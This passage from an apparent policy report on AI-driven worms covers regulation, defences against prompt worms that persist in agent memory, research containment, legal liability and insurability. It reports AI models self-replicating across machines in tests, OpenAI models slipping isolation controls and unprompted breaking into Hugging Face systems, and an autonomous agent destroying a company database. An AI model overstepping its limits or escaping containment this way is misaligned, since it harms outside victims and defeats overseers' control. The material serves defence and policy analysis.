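| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations; regulators can add others | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
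| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the strictest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours |

The EU law comes closest to addressing self-replication. Its preamble mentions the risk of models "making copies of themselves", though a preamble creates no duties. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show they comply, covers cyberattacks and loss of control. METR, which tests AI models, wrote an example company framework for the code. This *Safety Security Framework* (2025) names self-replication as one way people could lose control of a model.

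California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. WannaCry would have been a borderline case, based on GovAI's estimate of its damage.

The thresholds for training leave out many of the models a worm could carry. A common estimate of the computing used in training is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. Alibaba said that it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. A 27-billion-parameter model trained on that much text would need

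6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations,

or a little over half the EU threshold and about 6 percent of California's. Qwen3.6-27B, which spread across four countries in the Palisade test, has this many parameters. Lower thresholds would cover more such models, but also many harmless ones from small developers.

All three laws place their duties on developers. They don't apply to someone who downloads a model and builds a worm around it, and they can't remove copies that people already have. They also don't cover the harness or the captured machines. Guan and colleagues see the same difficulty for regulators, since "no single vendor controls the model, the hardware, or the harness."

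A US federal law might not change this. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed one that would build on the California and New York acts and an Illinois bill, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI A Markup*. In a later proposal, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI goes further and asks governments to require developers, companies that host models, companies that offer AI products and users to secure the systems they control. That duty could cover the owners of machines with graphics processors, the only people who can cut off a worm that runs on captured hardware.

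### What agent platforms can do against prompt worms

Makers of agent software have more control over prompt worms, because these worms depend on how an agent stores and rereads text. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe a lasting infection as three events in a fixed order:

W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A

An attack can happen in three steps. The agent writes text influenced by an attacker to a file, later reads the file back into the model's input, and then does something risky, such as changing its settings or messaging other agents. Ordinary permission checks miss this sequence because the agent is allowed to take each step.

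Zha and Wang examined three open-source agent programs and found 31 places where an agent could save text that later returned to the model. In 26 of them, the text was presented as part of a user's message, and models followed text presented this way more often than text in their background instructions.

The proposed defence interrupts a worm's spread at several points. It stops an agent from rereading untrusted text that it has saved, locks the configuration files that load automatically, and keeps free-form summaries out of trusted memory. An agent that has to read outside content temporarily loses the ability to take risky actions.

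The defence blocked every attack in the study without disrupting ordinary tasks, and Zha and Wang prove that it prevents worms from spreading through saved files. The proof holds only if the platform tracks untrusted text wherever it goes, including after a model summarises or rewords it. That may be difficult in a real product, where most of what an agent reads comes from outside.

Zha and Wang used language models to write worm text that survives summarising, and their worm spread between different agent programs without being adapted to each. Platforms therefore should not count on prompt worms fading as agents reword them, even though AgentWorm did.

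Default settings may be the quickest thing for a platform to change. OpenClaw, for example, could turn on the sandbox that stopped AgentWorm by default. Once installed, that update would protect people who never look at their settings. Model providers could act faster by blocking a known worm's text for every agent that uses their models, though this wouldn't protect agents that run an open-weight model locally.

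### Containing research on worms

Researchers who build worms to study them could also release one by accident. The Toronto team used four layers of containment. The first blocked all network traffic from the virtual machines unless a rule allowed it. The second was a server that imitated the internet by supplying software packages stored in advance. The third closed the remaining routes out of the laboratory's own servers. The fourth was a cryptographic check to prevent anyone from accidentally starting the worm outside the test environment. Another program monitored these controls and restored any that failed.

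Guan and colleagues want reviewers to assess containment plans separately from a study's scientific merit, with minimum standards for isolation, monitoring and emergency shutdown. An incident at OpenAI in 2026 supports the idea of outside review. During internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had told them to attack. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated its abilities.

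The Toronto team also left details of the worm's tools and reasoning process out of its paper. It plans to publish the test network but to share the worm's code only with vetted researchers. Guan and colleagues propose common rules for such decisions, based on how biologists review dangerous research and how security researchers disclose software flaws. Zha and Wang followed the security researchers' practice, warning the makers of the affected agent programs before publication and withholding the programs' names. Palisade publicly released its prompts, setup scripts and other experimental code. The release may have given attackers little, because the targets were simple and the harnesses were general-purpose tools, but without common rules each group judges that risk alone.

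## Who could be held liable for the damage

A worm's victims may try to recover their losses from the many people who contributed to the outbreak. The person most clearly to blame is often beyond the reach of the courts, and the others have strong defences. Companies that lose income have weaker claims than people who are injured or lose private property.

### An example outbreak

Suppose someone abroad downloads an open-weight model, combines it with a harness that another person has published, and releases the result as a worm. The worm enters an animation studio's network through a flaw in its router and installs the model on the studio's graphics processors. From there it attacks a food distributor that has not installed a patch released six weeks earlier, and wipes the distributor's computers. Restoring them costs the distributor $400,000, and it loses $2.6 million in profit while it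 cannot trade. The worm also reaches an employee's home computer and destroys the family's photographs.

| Who | Legal basis for a claim | Main obstacle | Could they pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who released the worm | Deliberate damage | Anonymous, abroad or both | Almost never in full |
| Author of the harness | Negligence, or helping the attacker | Proving what the author knew or should have foreseen | Rarely, if an individual |
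| Developer of the model | Negligence, perhaps product liability | Showing what reasonable care required | Often, but not for a worldwide outbreak |
| Maker of the router | Negligence or product liability | Limits on claims for lost income | Large brands usually, small ones often not |
| Animation studio | Negligence | Proving that its copy did the damage | Only a modest sum |
| Food distributor | None, since the loss is its own | Its failure to patch may reduce its claims | It bears whatever it cannot recover |

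### Criminal law and the Morris case

The main American precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Robert Tappan Morris's conviction for releasing the 1988 worm. Morris wanted to expose weak security and did not mean to disable computers. He designed the worm to skip machines that already had a copy, but had it copy itself anyway one time in seven so that defenders could not block it by making clean machines look infected. He underestimated how often copies would reach the same machine, and many machines crashed under the load. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but they arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network.

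The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, then applied to anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the loss as well as the access. The court disagreed, mainly because the 1984 version of the law had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, and in 1986 Congress changed the wording to put "intentionally" before only the access.

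Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his existing access, since he could lawfully use computers at several universities. The court replied that he had used the mail and user-lookup programs to break in, which was not their purpose, and that the worm guessed passwords on machines where he had no account. His sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

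Other defendants have made the same argument about intent. Another appeals court rejected it in *United States v. Sablan* (1996), which Kerr cites in an article for the *New York University Law Review*. Congress has since rewritten the provision so that intentional damage carries the heaviest penalties and reckless damage lighter ones. But someone who deliberately breaks in and unintentionally causes damage still commits a crime.

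The person who released the worm in the example therefore could not escape conviction by arguing that the model chose the attacks. Anyone who releases a program designed to break into strangers' computers intends unauthorised access, even without knowing which computers it will enter or how. Results that the person did not expect would mainly affect sentencing.

Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI and the law*, describe a ransomware attack, reported by the security firm Sysdig in July 2026, that an AI agent carried out with no person directing it. The agent took more than 600 actions, encrypted a company's database and then destroyed it. It also discarded the encryption key, so the attackers had nothing to sell back. Whoever launched the agent may have hoped for a ransom and not expected this result, but the *Morris* rule would still apply to them if they sent it to break in.

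### When nobody chose to release the worm

The same rule protects people who release a worm by accident. In 1986 Congress meant to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, according to a Senate report that the Second Circuit quoted. A researcher whose worm escaped from a laboratory would probably not be guilty of this offence, even if containment was poor.

The offence also would not easily fit an AI agent that began copying itself during an ordinary task. OpenAI's models broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems in 2026 without anyone telling them to. A court cannot punish a model, so prosecutors would need evidence that a person expected the break-in and went ahead anyway.

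Civil law handles such cases better, because a negligence claim requires only that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a new California law bars defendants in civil cases from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously. The victim still has to prove that the defendant was careless and that this caused the loss.

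### The attacker and the author of the harness

The distributor's strongest legal claim is against the person who released the worm, but that claim is usually the least useful. Someone has to identify the attacker, bring them before a court with jurisdiction and find assets to seize. An attacker with $50,000 could cover less than 2 percent of the distributor's $3 million loss, even if no other victim sued.

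The threat of damages does little to deter a judgment-proof defendant, one who cannot pay. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* that people who misuse AI are often judgment-proof, so victims look for someone richer who made the misuse possible.

The harness's developer might be easier to find. Their liability would depend on what they built and what they knew. Publishing a general-purpose harness, like those in the Palisade experiments, is ordinary software development. Someone who writes a harness specifically to spread malware, and gives it to a person who plans to release it, may be guilty of aiding the crime. A 2013 EU directive also requires member states to punish people who distribute programs designed mainly for such attacks, if they intend someone to use them that way.

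Without such intent, the distributor would have to sue for negligence. The author would reply that the attacker's later, deliberate crime broke the chain of causation and was the real cause of the damage. Courts do not always accept this defence. It is weakest when the defendant's conduct was careless precisely because it risked such a crime, as might be the case if someone published a complete worm harness with instructions. But even a successful claim against a hobbyist would recover little.

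### The developer of the model

Ramakrishnan, a professor at Yale Law School, writes that negligence is the only kind of civil liability for injuries that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. Product liability, which can hold a seller responsible for a defect without proof of carelessness, might also apply, but no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Even if software is a product, product liability generally requires a commercial sale or distribution, which many open-weight releases lack.

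Courts are reluctant to make suppliers of ordinary goods responsible for what customers do with them. They have held, for instance, that car dealers need not check whether buyers have a driving licence. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that makes sending email far more efficient and so helps a criminal send malware to more people. It would be implausible to hold the developer liable just for releasing the model. But he rejects the view of some in the AI industry that developers should never be liable for misuse.

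The distributor would also have to show what the developer should have done differently. Better refusals might not have helped, since the attacker could have removed them. The only sure precaution would have been to keep the weights private. According to Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, current US law doesn't count a decision not to build or release an AI system as a reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan thinks such a claim is more viable, since a model with more dangerous abilities needs a stronger justification for its release.

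Investigators may be able to trace the model fairly easily by comparing the file on a captured machine with weights that developers have published. Proving that the model's release made a difference is harder, because the attacker could have used another model if several similar ones were available.

Liability also depends on the type of loss. US courts often refuse compensation for pure economic loss, which is lost money that does not result from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. Without this rule, one accident could lead to an almost endless series of claims. A restaurant that had no food to serve because the distributor was closed would have a pure economic loss. The distributor could argue that its lost profit resulted from damage to its computers, but courts have disagreed about whether wiped data counts as damaged property.

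A large developer could easily pay the distributor's $3 million, but not the $100 billion that GovAI estimates a worst-case version of WannaCry or NotPetya could have cost. If the developer is based outside the US, an American victim would also need to find assets that a US court can reach or persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

### The maker of the router

Software licences usually exclude most liability for flaws. The studio probably accepted such a licence when it installed the router, so it may have little chance of recovering its losses from the router's maker. The distributor never agreed to the licence, so it is not bound by it. But because the distributor had no dealings with the maker, it would have to show that the maker owed a duty of care to strangers whom a hacked router might harm.

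The maker would also argue that the attacker's crime caused the damage, and would invoke the economic loss rule. The case against it would be strongest if it had known about the flaw for months and done nothing, or had shipped every router with the same password. Large manufacturers could often pay such a claim, but the makers of off-brand devices may have no assets that claimants can reach, or may no longer exist.

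### The infected studio and the unpatched distributor

The studio did not build the worm, but its carelessness may have let the worm use its graphics processors. The situation is similar when a driver leaves the keys in a car and a thief steals it and causes an accident. Most American courts have refused to hold the driver who left the keys liable, with exceptions when a theft was especially likely. The case against the studio would be stronger if the studio had left the machines running after its internet provider warned it about the infection.

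The distributor would also have to prove that the studio's copy of the worm was the one that got in and did the damage. That would be difficult if several copies attacked the distributor, as happened to some machines in the Toronto experiment. Logs might show the address of the last machine in the chain, if the worm had not deleted them. If the distributor proved that the studio's copy was responsible, the studio could not usually escape liability just because somebody else would have done the same damage a little later.

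If it could, the studio would still argue that its carelessness caused the distributor no additional loss. Suppose nine other copies were also attacking the distributor, each with the 44 percent success rate of a single attempt in Toronto. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would get in is 1 − 0.56⁹, or about 99.5 percent. The real figure would be lower, but one infected machine may still make little difference to whether the distributor was breached.

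A company whose AI agent passed on a prompt worm could face a different claim. An employer is normally liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Weil and colleagues think courts could plausibly extend this rule to AI agents. The company might then be liable for the messages its agent sent to customers, without proof that the company itself had made a mistake.

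The distributor's own failure to install the patch could reduce any award. If a court found the distributor 40 percent to blame for its $3 million loss, it could recover at most $1.8 million. In many US states it would get nothing if it were more than half to blame. Waiting six weeks to install a patch is not always unreasonable, but courts may expect owners to act faster if AI-driven worms become common.

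### European law in December 2026

Consumers are in a better position in the European Union. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it online.

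Member states must bring their national laws into line by 9 December 2026. With fewer than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had prepared drafts, and five had made no known progress. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's new law takes effect the same day as the deadline.

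The new rules cover only products that enter the EU market after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December). Older products remain under a 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software counted as a product. For some years, therefore, many devices a worm could infect will be too old for the new rules.

Under the directive, a security flaw can make a product defective, and the manufacturer cannot escape liability by blaming the hacker who exploited it. Licence terms cannot exclude this liability, and national law cannot cap it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer, which could help people harmed through cheap foreign devices. The manufacturer is also liable if it could have supplied a necessary security update and did not. If the update was available and the victim carelessly failed to install it, a court may reduce the compensation or refuse it.

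The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. It can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to disallow this defence.

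None of this would help the food distributor, because only natural persons can claim for their losses. The distributor would have to rely on its contracts or on national negligence law. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes pure economic loss, property used only for work, and data used even partly for work. The employee's family could seek the cost of recovering its photographs if the worm had entered through a defect in the home computer's software. If the family could restore them from a backup for free, it would not normally be entitled to compensation for the data loss.

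The directive exempts free and open-source software that its maker develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a harness would therefore normally be exempt. Open-weight models are a harder case because a company can supply something commercially without charging for it, so a free download from a large AI company might not qualify. Some open-weight licences also restrict what users may do, whereas the exemption is for software that anyone may freely use, modify and share.

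Even a model that the directive covers might not count as defective just because a criminal can build a worm with it. The test is how much safety the public is entitled to expect, given the product's reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's preamble links foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which does not include releasing a worm. A victim would probably have a better case against the maker of the flawed software that let the worm in.

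The Cyber Resilience Act could strengthen such a case. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

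*EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Stanislavova, 2026) explains that digital products must meet security requirements to be sold in the EU from December 2027. Manufacturers that break the rules can be fined, but the money does not go to victims. The rules may help victims indirectly, because the Product Liability Directive presumes a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts non-commercial open-source software and places lighter duties on foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects for commercial use.

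The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped companies such as the distributor by making negligence claims over AI easier for individuals and businesses. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

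### Strict liability for developers

Weil wants courts or legislatures to make developers strictly liable for some harms from advanced AI. His model is the rule for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under that rule, a person who creates an unusual and serious risk pays for the resulting harm even after taking every reasonable precaution. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he argues that strict liability would lead developers to invest more in safety and release powerful systems more slowly.

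Ramakrishnan objects that a developer would bear all the costs of a release but receive only part of its benefits, so it might withhold a model that would do more good than harm. He thinks it might often be right to release even an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities once attackers have similar tools. Weil and others reply that governments can subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work, because a general subsidy would not stop a developer from disabling a particular useful feature to avoid lawsuits.

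Existing doctrine is another obstacle. US courts have generally applied the rule on abnormally dangerous activities to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. Many also refuse to apply it to common activities, and AI development may become one. A legislature could override both limits, but it would have to decide which AI abilities count as abnormally dangerous. The ability to attack power stations without human direction seems to qualify, but the ability to find flaws in complicated code is harder to classify because defenders need it too.

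Strict liability would spare the distributor from having to prove that the developer acted unreasonably. It could also make developers more cautious about publishing weights, since they would be liable even for a reasonable release. But the distributor would still have to show that the model contributed to its loss, overcome any limit on recovering economic losses, and find a developer that could pay.

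Ramakrishnan prefers to extend negligence law. Developers would have a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them, even if the resulting loss is purely economic. A victim could get a case to a jury just by showing that a model had behaved this way. Breaking into strangers' computers would seem to qualify, so the distributor could have a better claim. The developer could still answer that the attacker had retrained the model to remove its safeguards.

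### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability is a weaker deterrent when the damage could exceed what a developer owns. An essay by Weil in Noema explains that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, a larger one costs it nothing more. Weil's 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to a disaster. The developer would, in effect, pay in advance for the risk of causing more damage than it could compensate afterwards.

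Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and the developer could pay at most $20 billion. The expected damage is $500 million, but the developer's expected payment is 0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million. That leaves $480 million of expected damage that the developer has no financial reason to prevent. If there is also a 10 percent chance of a smaller incident that leads to a successful lawsuit, punitive damages of $480 million ÷ 0.1 = $4.8 billion in that lawsuit would add the missing $480 million to the developer's expected payment.

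The method fails if smaller incidents are too rare. If the chance of one were 1 percent, the award would have to be $48 billion, more than the developer could pay. Weil concedes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that his proposal would not work well if developers expected few warning incidents. He also warns that they might prevent the small incidents without reducing the larger risk, so he would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large one.

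Worms may suit this approach fairly well in one respect, because a small outbreak can have the same causes as a global one. A worm that infected 500 machines and stopped because of a bug would be a useful warning. But a victim of the small outbreak would first have to win an ordinary claim against the model's developer, which is difficult for all the same reasons as a claim against the distributor. US law also currently allows punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that did not occur. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route.

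Critics also question how much weight liability should carry. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier's argument that different liability rules in each state would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers. Ramakrishnan adds that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing their models' dangers. Larger awards could worsen this problem, because a company's own safety research might become evidence against it.

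### Duties of care for software makers

Another reform would target the insecure software that worms exploit. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed a law that would hold software makers liable if they failed to take reasonable security precautions. It would have stopped companies with market power from excluding all liability in their licences, while protecting companies that followed recognised secure development practices from liability. Congress had not passed such a law when Biden left office.

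This approach has practical advantages against a worm built on a free model. The router's maker is usually easier to identify than the attacker, often has money, and can still supply an update after the outbreak starts. A duty to supply updates would still apply if the worm used a model from a foreign developer or one that nobody could trace.

But the duty would cover only weaknesses the maker is responsible for, not reused passwords or badly configured servers. If one worm entered 50 companies through 50 different weaknesses, their lawsuits could involve dozens of makers, and some companies would have nobody to sue but the attacker.

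## Why insurers can pool ordinary losses but struggle with a worm's

A company with nobody to sue can still recover its losses if it has insurance. But premiums cover an insurer's claims only if few of its customers suffer a loss in the same year, and a worm could hit many of them at once.

### How pooling reduces risk

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects 100 losses, which would cost $100 million, so it has to charge each firm at least $10,000. It also needs money for years that are worse than average. The amount depends largely on the standard deviation, a measure of how much the total typically differs from $100 million.

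If there are n policies, each loss has a standard deviation of σ, and each pair of losses has a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the total = σ²[n + n(n − 1)ρ]

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. In this example, ρ is 0 if the losses are independent and 1 if the firms all lose money together or not at all. The first n in the brackets comes from each policy's own risk, and n(n − 1)ρ comes from the links between policies. With 10,000 policies, n(n − 1) is almost 100 million, so even a small correlation can make the second term much larger than the first.

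The risk per policy is the total's standard deviation divided by n. If ρ is 0, it equals σ/√n, which shrinks towards zero as the pool grows. If ρ is above 0, it never falls below σ√ρ, however many firms join.

In the example, σ is about $99,500. If losses are independent, expanding the pool from 100 firms to 10,000 cuts the risk per policy from $9,950 to $995. If ρ is 0.05, the same expansion cuts the risk only from about $24,300 to $22,300, and adding more firms would make almost no difference.

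Even a correlation of 0.05 could mean that a worm hits 23 percent of the firms in one year out of 100, while about 0.8 percent suffer unrelated losses in each of the other years. The insurer still pays $100 million a year on average, but it pays $2.3 billion in the year of the worm. If the correlation is 1, the worm hits all 10,000 firms in one year out of 100 and the insurer pays $10 billion, with no losses in the other 99 years.

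### What correlation does to the premium

An insurer holds capital to pay claims in bad years. Solvency II, the European Union's insurance rules, requires enough to survive all but the worst year in 200. Investors supply this capital and could lose it, so they expect a return. Suppose they want 8 percent a year more than a safe investment earns. Each firm's premium then has to cover its expected loss of $10,000 plus its share of that return.

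| | Independent losses | ρ = 0.05 | One worm hits all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation of the total | $10 million | $223 million | $995 million |
| Cost of a 1-in-200 year | $126 million | $2.3 billion | $10 billion |
| Capital needed above the expected total | $26 million | $2.2 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Premium per firm, before expenses | $10,200 | $27,700 | $89,200 |

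In the last column, insurance has almost no advantage over saving. A firm that set aside $1 million of its own would give up the same 8 percent return, or $80,000 a year, and lose $10,000 a year on average. Its total cost would be $90,000 a year, about the same as the premium.

The middle column also shows why the standard deviation alone can mislead. *Cyber Risk* (Lopez, Denuit and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Casualty Actuarial Society, warns that insurers often assume a portfolio's total loss follows a bell curve, as the Solvency II standard formula does. An insurer that made this assumption with a standard deviation of $223 million would hold about $570 million of capital, only a quarter of what it would need. The 1-in-200 rule would also not require the insurer to hold any capital for the worm if it struck once in 300 years instead of once in 100.

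Prices for natural disaster insurance follow a similar pattern. *The market for catastrophe risk* found that catastrophe reinsurance is expensive relative to expected losses, and that most insurers buy relatively little of it for the largest events, where it should in theory be most valuable. The paper's preferred explanation is a restricted supply of capital.

### Other conditions for insurance

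Independence is one of several conditions that make a risk insurable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six, adapted from a list Baruch Berliner published in 1982. Losses should happen by chance, be independent of one another and have a known maximum. Insurers should be able to estimate how likely and how large losses are. The premium has to suit both sides, and policyholders should not cause losses on purpose or become careless because they have cover, a problem called moral hazard.

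An AI-driven worm meets some of these conditions. For example, the policyholder doesn't choose to be attacked, though neglecting security can make an attack easier. The table compares a worm with a hurricane, which insurers cover, on the conditions that cause the most trouble.

| Condition | Hurricane | AI-driven worm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | Not within a region, but largely between distant ones | Not within or between regions |
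| A stable past to learn from | Long records, though the climate is changing | No claims yet, and attackers' tools change within months |
| An opponent who does not adapt | Yes | No |
| Losses limited in place and time | One region, usually for days | Possibly worldwide, for weeks or longer |
| A worst case that insurers can state | Roughly, from the value of buildings in its path | Only by capping what each policy pays |

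Insurers have limited data on ordinary cyberattacks. Lopez and colleagues cite a survey of French companies that bought cyber insurance through brokers, in which insurers paid out 167 percent of the premiums they collected. Without 4 of the 182 claims, the figure would have been 85 percent. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) started with a commercial database of more than 132,000 cyber events, but only 3,792 had the financial and company information needed for its model.

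Incidents are also recorded late. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, found that the median incident in the same database came to light 33 days after it happened, and the average one after 182 days. Incidents then took more than two years on average to enter the database. Counts for recent years are therefore too low. After correcting for the delay, they found that the number of malicious incidents had grown exponentially for two decades.

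Insurers can respond to such changes by repricing policies at renewal, usually once a year. A new open-weight model or a widely shared harness could make the price wrong within months. AI shortens the time between the appearance of a risk and the resulting losses, and Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026), an opinion article, argues that insurability depends on that interval because insurers use it to price the risk and companies use it to reduce their exposure.

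Attackers, unlike hurricanes, also respond to what defenders and insurers do. A worm's maker can change the harness after a popular defence starts to work. According to Lopez and colleagues, authorities advise insurers against routinely covering ransom payments, because doing so would make policyholders a target.

### Losses too large to average out

Pooling can fail even when losses are independent, if a few of them are large enough. Statisticians describe such losses with a tail index, α. For large values of x, the chance that a loss exceeds x is roughly

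P(loss > x) ≈ C/x^α

where C is a constant. The smaller α is, the more common very large losses are, and the "heavier" the tail.

With α at 1.5, losses above $10 million are about 32 times rarer than losses above $1 million, so the largest losses add fairly little to the average. With α at 0.7, they are only about 5 times rarer. Each tenfold range of loss sizes then adds about twice as much to the average as the range below it, so the average is infinite, as it is whenever α is 1 or less. The variance is infinite whenever α is below 2, so the formula for pooling does not apply.

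No real loss is infinite, as Lopez and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, an infinite average means that the average of past claims never stabilizes, because eventually a new claim dwarfs all the earlier ones. Insurers and reinsurers then have no reliable expected loss on which to base a premium.

Ibragimov and Walden (2007), in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, examined what pooling does to such risks. They used stable distributions, a family that keeps its shape when independent losses are added together. The total of n losses has the same distribution as one loss, stretched by a factor of n^(1/α). Dividing by n gives the change in the spread of the average loss per policy:

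n^(1/α) ÷ n = n^(1/α − 1)

| Tail index α | Spread of the average with 100 policies | With 10,000 policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the bell curve) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 7.2 | 52 |

How well pooling works depends on the tail index, α, which is lower when extreme losses are more likely. At an α of 1.5, pooling still works, but less well than for ordinary risks. At 0.7, the average loss in a pool of 10,000 policies is 52 times as spread out as the loss on one policy. Each new policy adds a premium and another chance of an enormous loss, and when α is below 1, the largest loss grows faster than the premiums. Ibragimov (2009), in *Portfolio diversification and value at risk under thick-tailedness*, likewise found that pooling increases risk when tails are extremely heavy but still helps when they are moderately heavy.

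Researchers disagree about whether cyber losses have a finite average. Eling and colleagues estimated tail indices from large databases of publicly reported incidents and found an infinite average in most cases, with the tail for malicious incidents getting heavier. By contrast, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analysed complaints to the Gendarmerie, one of France's national police forces. Its estimate of the tail index α was well above 1, so the average loss was finite, but the variance was infinite.

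Differences in the data may explain part of the disagreement. Public databases tend to cover incidents that make the news or end in court, while police also receive reports from small victims. Estimates of α also depend on a handful of the largest losses. Neither study resolves the disagreement for worms, because both measured losses from individual incidents, not the total that one worm would cause across thousands of companies.

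Natural disasters also cause heavy-tailed losses, so heavy tails do not set cyber risk apart from them. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* puts cyber losses in the same range as natural catastrophes. *Asymptotic Analysis of Optimal Diversification in Catastrophe Risk Pooling* (2025) studied losses from the US government's flood insurance programme and found them so heavy-tailed that their average was infinite too. A heavy tail makes a worm expensive to insure, but a worm differs from a flood because its losses are correlated across regions.

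### When one firm's risk depends on its neighbours

Insurers can normally lower their costs by rewarding customers who take precautions. This works less well if a careful firm can still catch a worm from a careless one. Kunreuther and Heal modelled this problem in *Interdependent Security* (2002), using airlines' baggage checks as their main example and computer networks as another.

Two firms are each deciding whether to pay c for protection. An unprotected firm has a probability p of suffering an attack from outside, which would cost it L. If a firm's neighbour is unprotected, there is also a probability q that an attack will reach the firm through the neighbour. Protection stops attacks from outside but not those that arrive through the neighbour, and a second attack does no further damage.

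If the neighbour has protection, buying it is worthwhile when c is less than pL. If the neighbour does not, c must be less than p(1 − q)L, because the money is wasted whenever the attack comes through the neighbour.

In Kunreuther and Heal's example, a loss (L) is 1,000 and protection costs 185. An unprotected firm has a 0.2 chance (p) of causing its own loss, and any firm with an unprotected neighbour has a 0.1 chance (q) of a loss spreading from that neighbour. Protection is worth 200 to a firm whose neighbour has it but only 180 to a firm whose neighbour does not, so each firm wants it only if the other buys it too. If both buy it, each pays 185. If neither does, each has an expected loss of 280, but neither would gain by buying protection alone.

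The incentive weakens as a computer network grows, because a single unprotected machine can infect all the others. If none of a firm's n − 1 neighbours has protection, the most it should pay is

pL(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

With the same numbers, this falls from 180 for two firms to 77 for ten and about 1 for fifty.

Separate insurers cannot easily solve the problem. Each pays for its own customers' losses, whoever caused them, so a careless firm's insurer does not pay for the damage that firm causes to other insurers' customers. A careful firm's insurer can offer a discount only for the part of the risk that the firm's own protection removes. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a single insurer covering everyone could require every firm to buy protection and give them all the full discount.

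The model assumes that a firm's own protection does nothing against an attack that comes through a neighbour. This is realistic when firms trust each other's systems, as M.E.Doc's customers trusted its updates before NotPetya. It is less realistic for a worm that crosses the open internet, because the worm has to break into each firm separately, and a firm without exploitable weaknesses keeps it out whichever machine it comes from.

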